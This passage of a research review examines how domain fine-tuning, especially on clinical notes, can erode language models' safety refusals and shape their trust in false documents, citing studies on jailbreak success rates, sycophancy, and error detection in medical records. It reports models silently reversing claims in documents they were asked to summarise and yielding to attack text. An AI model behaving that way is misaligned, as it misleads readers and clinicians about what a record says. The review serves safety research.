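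The Qwen version of Aloe shows how much the result depends on which general model is used for comparison. Tanwar and colleagues confirm that its developers also started from an untuned model. In MedHarm, it gave unsafe responses to 22.6% of the requests, close to the Llama version's 23.9%. But the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 20.7%, so the medical model looks only slightly worse.

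The two studies' results for UltraMedical conflict, probably because their tests differ. In MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly everything, so a related medical model could do much worse but hardly any better. In the robot study, all 17 models in the Llama family broke the principles in more than 60% of trials, which left less room to get worse. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier work in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation often complied when they had to produce structured output. If Llama's refusals don't carry over to robot commands, fine-tuning can't remove many of them there.

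UltraMedical might also look safer because it is worse at controlling the robot. A model that fails to write a usable command may do no harm, and the judge could count that as safe. The researchers also tested harmless instructions, but their main measure counted explicit refusals, so it might have missed such failures. MedHarm is the more relevant test for a question about conversation or notes, though the doubt about UltraMedical's starting model still applies.

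### Law and finance

Outside medicine, the most direct evidence comes from small models. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports 216 training runs on three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. Of these runs, 54 used plain domain fine-tuning and the rest added a method meant to protect the safeguards. The healthcare data consisted of exam questions and questions about research abstracts. The legal data came from court decisions and contracts, and the finance data from questions and answers about money and sentences from financial news.

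He measured refusals on 200 harmful requests. He also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw popular misconceptions. A higher score means the model gives more probability to true answers. The table shows results for the two models that refused most requests before fine-tuning, averaged over three runs on unaltered data.

| Training | Gemma-2 2B, not refused | Llama 3.2 1B, not refused | Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA |
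|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 8.5% | 0.531 | 0.434 |
| Healthcare | 11.8% | 13.3% | 0.462 | 0.408 |
| Legal | 2.2% | 10.2% | 0.523 | 0.456 |
| Finance | 4.3% | 11.2% | 0.475 | 0.456 |

Fine-tuning modestly weakened refusals in Gemma and Llama in every field, most with healthcare data and least with legal data. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning. The effect on truthfulness depended more on the model. Gemma's truthfulness score fell by between 10% and 13% after healthcare and finance training, while Llama's rose slightly after legal and finance training. A model can therefore refuse less without becoming less truthful.

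The legal result comes closest here to testing institutional documents, since the training data included contracts and court decisions. It may understate the effect because training cut every example off at 512 tokens, and many contracts and decisions are much longer. If the answer came after the cut, the model learned little from that example.

An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after training on legal text. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model often wrote a curly one, so many refusals were counted as compliance. After Paramkusham corrected this, the figure fell to 10.2%.

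This kind of mistake can make fine-tuning appear to have an effect when it has none, because fine-tuning changes a model's style and may change which refusals a program recognises. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns of the same problem and uses a language model to judge responses instead. Even the corrected figures count any response without a refusal phrase, including useless ones, so they probably overstate how often the models helped.

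For half of the domain runs, Paramkusham inserted misleading statements into about 60% of the inputs but mostly left the correct answer in place. This made no consistent difference to refusals or truthfulness. He didn't test whether this training made models better at resisting misleading statements in a prompt, which would have been more informative about trust.

One method meant to protect safeguards supports the idea that models drift towards answering. Paramkusham trained each model on responses that people had preferred in a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of these responses are helpful answers and few are refusals. On its own, this training raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma failed to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%, more than twice the figure after healthcare training.

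### What the size of the loss depends on

The style of the training data seems to matter more than its subject. Cao and colleagues trained seven of their models three times on each of five datasets, using only 1,600 examples each time. Of the two general instruction sets, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18. A set of coding instructions did so in 15. Medical exam questions from MedQA left refusals within a few points of the original in every model, and school mathematics problems did the same in all but one. Open-ended instructions resemble the requests a model should sometimes refuse, while exam questions call for a fixed kind of answer.

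Other results for MedQA are less reassuring. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on MedQA cut refusal rates to 62–67%. MedQA also made up most of the healthcare data that raised Gemma's non-refusals by 10 points. Paramkusham used smaller models than Cao and colleagues and trained them for three passes over 9,502 examples. Longer training may explain why their results differ, but nobody has tested this directly.

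The clearest evidence on style comes from *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which changed how training answers were written while trying to preserve their meaning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 on medical questions and answers, and separately on material about Singapore's culture. They then asked it 5,000 harmful questions directly and another 5,000 with added text designed to defeat its safeguards.

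| Training data for Llama-3 | Unsafe answers, direct | Unsafe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Medical, as published | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medical, reformatted as lists | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| Medical, reformatted and without a role | 3.0% | 45.7% |
| Singapore, as published | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Singapore, plain format | 3.1% | 33.5% |
| Singapore, plain format, no mention of being an AI | 39.3% | 90.4% |

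Rewriting the medical answers as structured lists almost eliminated the loss of safety on direct questions. Removing an instruction that told the model to act as a medical professional helped further, especially under attack. Thousands of answers in the Singapore data included phrases such as "as an AI", often to say that the information might be out of date. Without those phrases, the harmless Singapore material weakened the safeguards on direct questions more than the medical data had.

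The formatting result has another possible explanation. Li, Chen and colleagues had a later Llama model rewrite the answers, so the new text may have changed Llama-3 less because it resembled what Llama-3 would have written anyway. Reformatting helped much less in Mistral, a model from another developer, where unsafe answers to direct questions fell from 41.2% to 37.7%. The phrases about being an AI also admitted uncertainty, so removing them also removed examples of caution.

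Subject matter could still affect which safeguards weaken. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed training that combines task data with safety data. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that

extra loss on the task ≤ λ × Σ p(x) · KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

Here λ is the weight given to the safety data, p(x) is how often request x appears in that data, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. The sum covers only requests that appear in both datasets, so if they share none, the bound is zero and the model can learn the task perfectly without giving up safety. The model can't match both datasets when they share many requests but contain different answers to them.

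Medical data probably overlaps a good deal with safety data, because a question about a dangerous dose can come from a toxicologist or from someone planning harm. The MedHarm results for anaesthesia fit this. UltraMedical gave unsafe responses to 92.7% of requests in that category, its weakest, and Li, Sun and colleagues point out that legitimate teaching and harmful guidance there use much the same words. But anaesthesia was also the weakest category for the general models, so fine-tuning didn't create the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested their theory with general instructions in place of safety data, and measured loss instead of refusals.

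The content of the training answers also matters when the advice is dangerous. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on deliberately reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly worse on a benchmark of aligned behaviour. Training on insecure code did this in only 28% of runs. The result is weak evidence about clinical notes, because ordinary documentation errors are very different from a whole dataset of reckless advice, but it shows that a harmless style wouldn't protect a model from harmful content.

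Small differences between models may also be noise. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Compliance with harmful requests typically differed by five points between seeds, and by as much as 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up had surprisingly large effects on safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions can change with the benchmark and the judge. A rise from 1.6% to 4.8% in a single medical model is therefore weak evidence of harm, but a rise to 61.2% is far too large to dismiss as noise.

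Loss of refusals is a general risk of fine-tuning, but it does not always happen. It has appeared in every family of models that Cao and colleagues tested and in medicine, law and finance, yet some datasets leave refusals almost untouched. These findings give reasons to expect either result from clinical notes. Notes are terse, written in a clinician's voice, and contain no refusals or mentions of being an AI, which might all weaken refusals. But writing a discharge summary or assigning billing codes is a narrow task with a fixed kind of output, more like the exam questions that did little damage to refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

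## Does a model that refuses less also doubt less?

In the few experiments that measured both refusal and doubt, the two mostly changed separately, with a partial exception for false claims on safety-related subjects. Weaker refusals after fine-tuning are therefore limited evidence that a model will accept a false note more readily. A model can recognize that a request is harmful without having to judge whether a statement is true. For example, a request for help with covert poisoning may contain nothing false, and a note that wrongly lists methotrexate as a daily drug doesn't ask the model to do anything harmful.

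### What could link refusal and doubt

To refuse a request or doubt a record, a model has to stop going along with its input. Hospital training data contains few examples of either. In a training set of thousands of discharge summaries, no answer declines the task, and few dispute an earlier note. If fine-tuning weakens refusals by making models more likely to answer every request, it could weaken doubt in the same way.

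A model might also still represent false statements as false internally but stop using that information in its output. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests as harmful while complying with them. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on clinical notes might internally represent a dose as wrong and still copy it into the summary.

Refusal and doubt seem to form at different stages of training, which is one reason to expect that one can change without the other. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants built from them. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read true and false statements, and defined its "truthfulness direction" as the difference between the average activity for true statements and the average for false ones. They computed a "refusal direction" the same way, using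 harmful and harmless requests.

The truthfulness directions of Llama-3.1-8B and its assistant version were very similar, and a probe built from the base model classified statements in the assistant about as accurately as the assistant's own probe. The refusal directions were quite different. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. A model's internal representation of truth therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining, while refusal depends much more on later training, so fine-tuning could damage refusal and leave the representation of truth intact. However, the test statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, and a model that represents truth internally won't necessarily challenge a false document.

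### How researchers measure trust in supplied text

The usual test creates a knowledge conflict. Researchers choose a fact the model has learned, put text that contradicts it in the prompt, and ask about it. They then calculate

reliance on context = answers that follow the supplied text ÷ conflicts tested

A high rate is good when the text corrects an outdated memory but bad when the text is false, so the rate measures acceptance of false statements only if the researchers know the text is false.

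The test also works only if the model knows the fact. In *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues kept only questions about people or things for which a model consistently gave a single answer. They padded the prompts with irrelevant text, and the two models they tested answered from memory more often as the prompts grew longer. A model reading a long hospital record might therefore be less likely to follow any one note, whether or not the note is right.

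Conflict tests cover only part of the problem with clinical notes. A model has learned how often people take methotrexate, but not whether a particular patient felt nauseous. If the note gets the nausea wrong, the model has no learned answer that conflicts with it.

### False sentences and false passages

Instruction tuning can make models more sceptical of the text they are given, but the effect depends heavily on how that text is written. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 764 to 870 facts about athletes, languages, company headquarters and capital cities. In one condition, the prompt stated a falsehood in a single sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then began the same sentence again for the model to finish. In the other, the prompt stated the falsehood in a short passage with invented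 supporting evidence, such as one that gave Russia's capital as Tokyo and cited the Russian government's website.

| Model | Followed false sentence, base → tuned | Followed false passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning cut acceptance of the bare sentences by 41 to 50 percentage points. With the passages, acceptance fell by about 12 points for Qwen and by less than three for the other two models.

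Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect. The share of passages that Llama did not follow rose from 1.7% to 4.6%, a slightly larger proportional increase than the rise from 32.5% to 73.7% for bare sentences. Tuning may therefore add some scepticism in both conditions, but too little to matter when a passage is persuasive. Besides giving invented evidence, the passages repeated the falsehood three to five times and ended with a question, so the experiment can't show whether the evidence, the repetition or the format made them persuasive.

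Pandere and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that determine whether it relies on the text or on its memory. They examined attention heads, small units that carry information from one part of the input to another. Tuning could have rewired the model, so that a largely new set of heads controlled this, or gated it, so that the same heads controlled it with different strengths.

The researchers scored each head by how much a small change in its output would move the model between the false answer and the true one. Eight or nine of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same before and after tuning, which suggests gating. To check that these heads caused the behaviour, they replaced the outputs of five heads that favoured the supplied text with their average values. Reliance on false sentences fell by 31 points in the base version of Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Doing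 the same to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect on average.

The connections between heads were less stable than the heads themselves, especially in Qwen, and the researchers could compare connections only for the single sentences. Still, the evidence for gating is fairly strong in these three small models. If scepticism depends on how strongly a fixed set of heads operates, further training on notes might reverse it without building anything new, though the researchers didn't test this.

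### What this implies for clinical notes

A clinical note is usually a connected passage in which the surrounding details seem to support each statement, and copy-forward may repeat an error several times. Notes are more like the false passages than the single sentences, so the scepticism that instruction tuning adds may give little protection against a false note. This is an inference, since none of the passages was a note and none of the facts was medical. Notes also contain bare entries, such as a line in a medication list, and we don't know whether a model would treat one as an isolated sentence or as part of the surrounding passage.

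Results from larger models suggest that a coherent passage isn't always enough. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that averaged 264 words and presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Within a pair, only the claim changed. One version agreed with what models generally believe and the other contradicted it. The researchers asked models to summarise each document and measured

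faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents − faithful summaries of contradicting ones

The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion version. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 32.3 points, and that model faithfully reported only two-thirds of the contradicting documents. The smaller Llama's small gap fits with the results of Pandere and colleagues, whose models were even smaller. Resistance to a well-written falsehood apparently grows with model size and with preference tuning, which increased the gap most sharply.

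This resistance would be much less useful to a clinician than it sounds. Zahraei and colleagues count it as a fault because the models were asked to report what the document said and often changed the claim without telling the reader. On safety-related subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 silently reversed the document's claim in 6.2% of summaries before preference tuning and in 46.9% afterwards. A model that did this to a clinical note would hide errors instead of flagging them, and would also reverse correct statements that it wrongly treated as false. When Claude Sonnet reasoned before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents that agreed with established beliefs.

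Models also overrode documents only when they firmly believed otherwise. On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, the gap was close to zero. By the same logic, even a large model would probably accept a plausible false statement about an individual patient.

### Instruction tuning can reduce the use of true context too

Earlier research also found that instruction tuning can make models rely less on supplied text. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025), several models' reliance on this text rose at first during tuning and then fell, although their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

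They trace the fall to training examples that include a document the model doesn't need. Early in training, the examples that can only be answered from the document have the highest loss, so the model learns to attend to documents. Later, it reduces its loss further by answering the other examples from memory, and it attends less to the documents. Removing every example without a document didn't prevent the fall, because many of the documents repeated things the model already knew.

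A model can use a document less without doubting it. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. Most instruction-tuned models missed it more often than their base versions did, even though nothing gave them a reason to distrust it. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A tuned model could therefore accept fewer false statements in notes because it overlooks more of their content, including true statements.

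Pandere and colleagues didn't use a chat template, which is another reason to be cautious about their figures. With one, their tuned models might have relied on the supplied text even less.

### Training a model to stay faithful to documents

Training on clinical notes differs from general instruction tuning because a model can't know a patient's history from pretraining, so it usually needs the notes in the prompt to reproduce a discharge summary. If Goyal and colleagues are right about the cause, a training example reduces reliance on the document only if the model could have answered from memory. Supervised fine-tuning on notes should therefore increase reliance on documents, although the ungrounded statements in clinicians' own summaries would work against this.

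An experiment on general text found such an increase. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three base models on about 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages and one without. They tested both versions on questions paired with a passage that contradicted common knowledge. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the passage, so a higher score means the model accepted more false text.

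| Base model | Followed the passage, trained without passages | Followed the passage, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Training with passages increased acceptance of false, contradicting text by an average of 15 points. It also improved the use of true passages, raising average performance across 11 tests of answering from documents.

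Lee and colleagues also trained some models on passages and answers that contradicted what the models had already learned. Models trained with the passages in the prompt memorised the false answers less than models trained on only the questions and answers, but they were better at following a passage at test time, whether it was true or false. A hospital model could similarly memorise few errors from its training notes and still become more likely to accept errors in new notes.

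This is the closest evidence so far that ordinary fine-tuning on documents makes models accept more false statements in the prompt. It doesn't establish genre deference, because the passages were general reference text and the researchers didn't test whether the effect was stronger for one kind of document. They also compared two ways of tuning a base model, whereas hospitals often start from a model already tuned as an assistant.

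Some developers cause this increase on purpose. Systems that look up documents before answering work badly if the model ignores what they find, so *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes training on passages that contradict the model's memory to teach it to trust retrieved evidence. Zahraei and colleagues tried something similar. They changed the preference data so that faithful summaries of contradicting documents counted as the better answers, and the faithfulness gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. Goyal and colleagues found that training on contradicting passages helped only on tasks similar to the training task, so a model trained this way on encyclopedia questions might not trust clinical notes any more than before. A hospital that used clinical notes for such training would have more reason to worry that its model trusted them too readily.

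Faithfulness training doesn't have to suppress doubt. A summary can repeat what a note says and add a separate warning that the dose looks wrong, and Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful. Instructions that forbid such warnings can cause problems. When Zahraei and colleagues told models not to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, most models became more faithful. But Gemma-3 12B had handled many socially sensitive claims by adding separate warnings, and its faithfulness on documents with such claims fell by 26.3 points.

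### When one changes and the other doesn't

Deference can increase while refusals stay about the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on ordinary conversations with the answers rewritten to sound warmer. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The two groups refused harmful requests at similar rates. Training two or three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style caused no comparable rise in errors, so the cause was probably warmth, not fine-tuning in general.

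The extra deference is about four points rather than 11, because the warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on questions where the user expressed no belief. The false claims came from users, so the experiment measured sycophancy rather than trust in documents. It is still good evidence that a normal result on a refusal test doesn't rule out greater deference.

Refusal and truthfulness can also move in opposite directions. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues found an internal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct associated with false answers and steered the model away from it. At a moderate strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark also rose, from 0.8% to 27.9%. Some attention heads contributed to both false answers and refusals, and the researchers suggest that this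 overlap explains the trade-off. If so, refusal and truthfulness depend partly on the same components, but weakening refusal doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful. However, the intervention was artificial, and strong steering can disrupt a model in other ways.

Paramkusham's results for Llama 3.2 1B show a similar separation after ordinary domain fine-tuning, but the differences are small. TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether a model questions a document in its prompt.

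Zahraei and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model that refuses less also doubts less. They trained Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with the usual safety examples and once without them. After preference tuning, the model trained without them scored 48.4 on a set of safety tests, about 40% below the other model's 80.1. Yet the two models overrode false documents almost equally often, with a faithfulness gap of 20.2 points without the safety examples and 21.8 with them.

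The results differed by subject, which the overall figures don't show. On safety-related documents, which included health misinformation, the model without safety examples overrode fewer false claims, and its faithfulness was 7.5 points higher. On ordinary facts and mathematics, it overrode slightly more. The experiment compared a model that never had safety training with one that did, so it doesn't show what happens when later fine-tuning wears safeguards away. And because an open warning counts as faithful, the difference in faithfulness doesn't show whether the model had stopped adding warnings.

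Refusal and doubt overlap most when a model expresses doubt by refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to summarise 46.6% of the false documents on safety-related subjects. Fine-tuning that weakened its refusals could directly remove this protection, which might matter for a note with an obviously lethal dose. But a model has no reason to refuse a note that records an injection for the wrong knee.

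## Can models find errors in notes, and can training keep them looking?

When a model repeats a false statement from a note, it may not know that the statement is false, or it may know and fail to use that knowledge. Asking it to look for errors helps to tell the two apart. If it misses the error even when asked, the likely cause is ignorance. If it finds the error when asked but still acts on it in another task, it has the knowledge and doesn't use it, as a deferential model would. The other task should call for judgement, such as recommending treatment, and not just for a summary. The useful measure is

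unused knowledge = errors found when asked but accepted in the other task ÷ errors found when asked

As an invented example, suppose a model finds 70 of 100 planted errors when asked to look for them, but accepts 42 of those 70 when it recommends treatment. Its unused knowledge, the share of the errors it found that it still accepts, is 60%. If fine-tuning on notes raised that share to 80% and the model still found the same 70 errors, it would have become more deferential to the notes without losing any medical knowledge.

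No study appears to have given the same models the same notes both to check for errors and to use in another task, such as summarizing. Liu and colleagues counted how often models carried planted diagnoses into summaries, but never asked those models whether the diagnoses had any support. Error-detection benchmarks test whether models can find errors, but not how the models use the same notes in other tasks.

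### Finding one wrong sentence

The best-known of these benchmarks is MEDEC. Each text is either correct or contains one wrong sentence. The model must decide which and, if there is an error, identify the sentence and correct it. The errors concern diagnosis, cause, treatment or management. The test set consists of 597 texts based on medical exam cases and 328 real hospital notes from the University of Washington, into which annotators inserted errors by hand.

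Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, tested ten models with the benchmark's standard prompt, then used an automatic method called GEPA to improve the prompt for seven of them. In GEPA, a second model uses the tested model's mistakes and the right answers to rewrite the prompt. The method keeps any version that does best on at least one validation text, and it doesn't change the tested model's parameters.

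| Model | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3% | 51.4% |

Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same benchmark, so GPT-5 with the better prompt falls between them. With the standard prompt, Grok 4 scored 67.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.7%. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The two smallest models scored close to 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

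The low scores with the standard prompt don't mean that the models trusted the notes too much. Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-based texts. Its accuracy on the exam-based texts was 60.2%, so if about half of them contain an error, it must have flagged more than 90% of those that do. Judged by its acceptance rate alone, it would look suitably sceptical. The optimised prompts mostly made the models less suspicious, for example by telling them to treat acceptable variations in practice as correct. With these prompts, the models raised substantially fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors.

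How readily a model flags errors therefore depends heavily on how the request is worded. The MEDEC prompt instructs the model to check every sentence and states that the text may contain one error. In Omar and colleagues' study, models given a milder instruction to look for incorrect information still missed 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes. The two tests used different errors and models, so wording may explain only part of the difference in results.

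Having a model judge the same note several times can also help. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two copies of a model judge each note separately, and a third settles disagreements after reading both sets of reasoning. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MEDEC from 53.9% to 69.5%, and that of the best model tested, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, from 69.6% to 77.0%. Neither model received further training, so the original scores understated what the models could do with the knowledge they already had.

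### Medical models on the same kind of task

Specialist medical models have no clear advantage at finding errors. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in English, Chinese and Arabic, made mostly by rewriting exam cases as notes with either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. The table shows three medical models and four others. The middle column is a stricter test of knowledge because a model gets credit only for locating the error.

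| Model | Detection, English | Location, English | Detection, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 50.5% | 43.8% | 52.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 54.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 57.4% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.9% | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 49.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.4% | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Doubao-1.5 | 77.9% | 77.4% | 75.0% |

MedGemma-27B's location score is less than half its detection score, so it reached many correct verdicts without identifying the sentence that contained the error. An experiment on knowledge that models have but don't use should therefore count an error as found only if the model identifies that sentence.

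MedGemma is especially relevant because, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues, it was trained partly on electronic health records. They suggest that the medical models did poorly because their training concentrated on medical knowledge, whereas finding errors also requires broader reasoning and tolerance of messy text. But they didn't test Gemma, so we can't tell from their comparison whether medical training helped or hurt. They also tested each model with a particular prompt, and the MEDEC results show that a better prompt can raise a score by more than ten points. Myles and colleagues cite earlier work finding that researchers often tune prompts more carefully for medical models than for general ones. A fair test of a matched pair would optimise the prompt separately for each model.

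The evidence on medical models' general ability is more favourable. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including MEDEC, and concluded that medical fine-tuning almost always improved performance. That conclusion covers many kinds of task, so a fine-tuned model could improve overall and still be worse at finding errors. The study also found that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions. MEDEC requires answers in an exact format, so a scoring program might mark a correct verdict as wrong.

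### Checking notes against tables and images

MEDEC tests only errors that a reader could spot with medical knowledge. Many real errors look plausible until a reader checks another part of the record. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of checking on 105 real notes from MIMIC-III, with no planted errors. Annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes, such as a drug or a symptom, with the hospital's tables of test results, prescriptions and observations. The tables did not support 2,195 of the items (27%). The unsupported share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes.

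An unsupported item may still be true. A nurse may have seen a rash that nobody entered in a table, and the tables can be wrong. The 27% therefore measures how often two parts of the record disagree, and the share of false statements could be much lower.

Kwon and colleagues also built a system in which a language model extracts items from a note, looks up the relevant table entries and labels each item consistent or inconsistent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it labelled 73% to 80% of the items correctly, depending on the type of note, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. This score is a poor measure of how many inconsistencies it caught, because 84% of the items in physicians' notes were consistent, so a system that found every item and labelled them all consistent would have scored about 84% on those notes.

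The system labelled 29% to 50% of the items correctly with MedGemma-27B and 55% to 60% with Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size. The researchers conclude that the task depends on reasoning over tables as well as on medical knowledge. Every model's most common mistake was reaching a verdict before collecting enough evidence. The system also doesn't check medical history or future plans, because the tables mainly cover the current stay, so an old diagnosis that clinicians keep copying forward might never be checked.

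A checker for chest X-ray reports did much better on a more artificial test. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) used an image classifier to score each X-ray for nine findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They fine-tuned a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to compare these scores with the written report. The model flagged 97.7% of inconsistent pairs and 0.6% of consistent ones.

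A model can't do well on this test by reading the report alone. The researchers took two real reports, one that affirmed a finding and one that didn't, and two sets of scores from other patients, one high and one low for that finding. They paired each report with each set of scores, so every report appears once in a consistent pair and once in an inconsistent pair. A model that ignores the scores can get only half of the answers right.

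The 97.7% isn't a rate of catching radiologists' mistakes, because the pairs combine different patients' data, a rule-based program produced the reference labels from the reports, and the classifier can be wrong about an image. On a second test that included reports with more ambiguous wording, overall accuracy fell from 98.5% to 93.4%. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to check a document against separate evidence when its training requires it to.

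### Why planted errors may be easier to find

Cheng and colleagues adopted that design because an earlier version of their test had failed. In that version, they inserted errors into the text of reports, and a model that saw only the report, not the scores, reached an F1 of 90.5 out of 100. The edited text evidently contained clues. Models might also do well on other benchmarks with inserted errors by spotting sentences that look edited.

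A planted error also tends to conflict with the text around it. When researchers change a diagnosis in an exam case, the symptoms and test results still point to the right answer. But a clinician who has made a wrong diagnosis may write the whole note to support it, emphasising the symptoms that fit, and later notes may repeat the diagnosis. The notes would then be coherent, with no contradiction that a model could use to find the error.

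Most planted errors are also contained in a single sentence. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that models rarely missed simple substitutions of one term for another, but often missed errors that required linking several sentences. They also missed more errors in long notes with several plausible candidate errors. A full hospital record is much longer than a benchmark text and contains many more of them.

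Omissions are probably the largest gap. They made up most of the errors in the covert recordings and the filmed ward rounds, but MEDEC tests whether models can find a wrong sentence, not whether they notice a missing one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking AI-written notes tend to overlook what the notes leave out. One of its prompts shows how this can happen. The prompt's central question directs the model to consider each thing in the note that differs in wording from the transcript, so a symptom missing from the note would never come up.

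Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones, because exam writers design wrong answers to be tempting, while a real slip, such as recording the wrong knee, can be obvious. With the standard prompt, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the exam-based texts to 57.6% on the real hospital notes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 62.5% to 71.9%. Annotators had planted the errors in both sets, so this comparison shows the effect of the surrounding text but not how models would handle natural errors.

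### Training that rewards checking

The X-ray checker offers the most direct evidence that training can teach a model to check. Fine-tuning on 1,816 labelled pairs raised the language model's accuracy at classifying pairs from 52.7% to 98.5%.

Labels copied from a note reward a model for trusting it completely. In the X-ray training data, however, each report is inconsistent half the time, so a model that reads only the report can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to each verdict. Its average loss is then −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats, and it can improve only by using the scores. Hospital developers could build similar data by pairing notes with laboratory values that only sometimes agree with them.

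Even with the right data, the researchers' first training method reached only 51% to 59% on the main test, worse than a set of keyword rules. They revised it after seeing that result, although they compared the new versions on separate data. They trained the model only to check reports, so it is unknown whether this training would make it less likely to repeat a false finding when asked for a summary.

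Notes with marked errors are another possible source of training data. MEDEC includes 2,189 training texts with the wrong sentences marked and corrected. Myles and colleagues used these texts only to improve prompts. GPT-5 then improved by 10 points on exam-based texts like those in the training data and by 15 on real hospital notes, which are a different kind of text. MediFact, an earlier system that combines a traditional classifier with a question-answering component, scored 73.7%, above GPT-5 with the standard prompt. Training on planted errors could also teach a model to recognise signs of editing, as the failed X-ray test suggests.

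The effect of training on marked errors depends on what the annotators compare the text with. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) includes guidelines for marking errors in summaries written for patients. Annotators mark a procedure as an error if the clinician's account of the hospital stay doesn't mention it. If that account wrongly records a procedure, they won't mark a summary that repeats the mistake. Training on such labels should reduce invented details, but it doesn't train the model to question the clinician's account and might strengthen its trust in it.

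No published study appears to have tested source tags on notes, and the experiments on invented sources suggest that tags alone would do little.

### Methods that restore refusals

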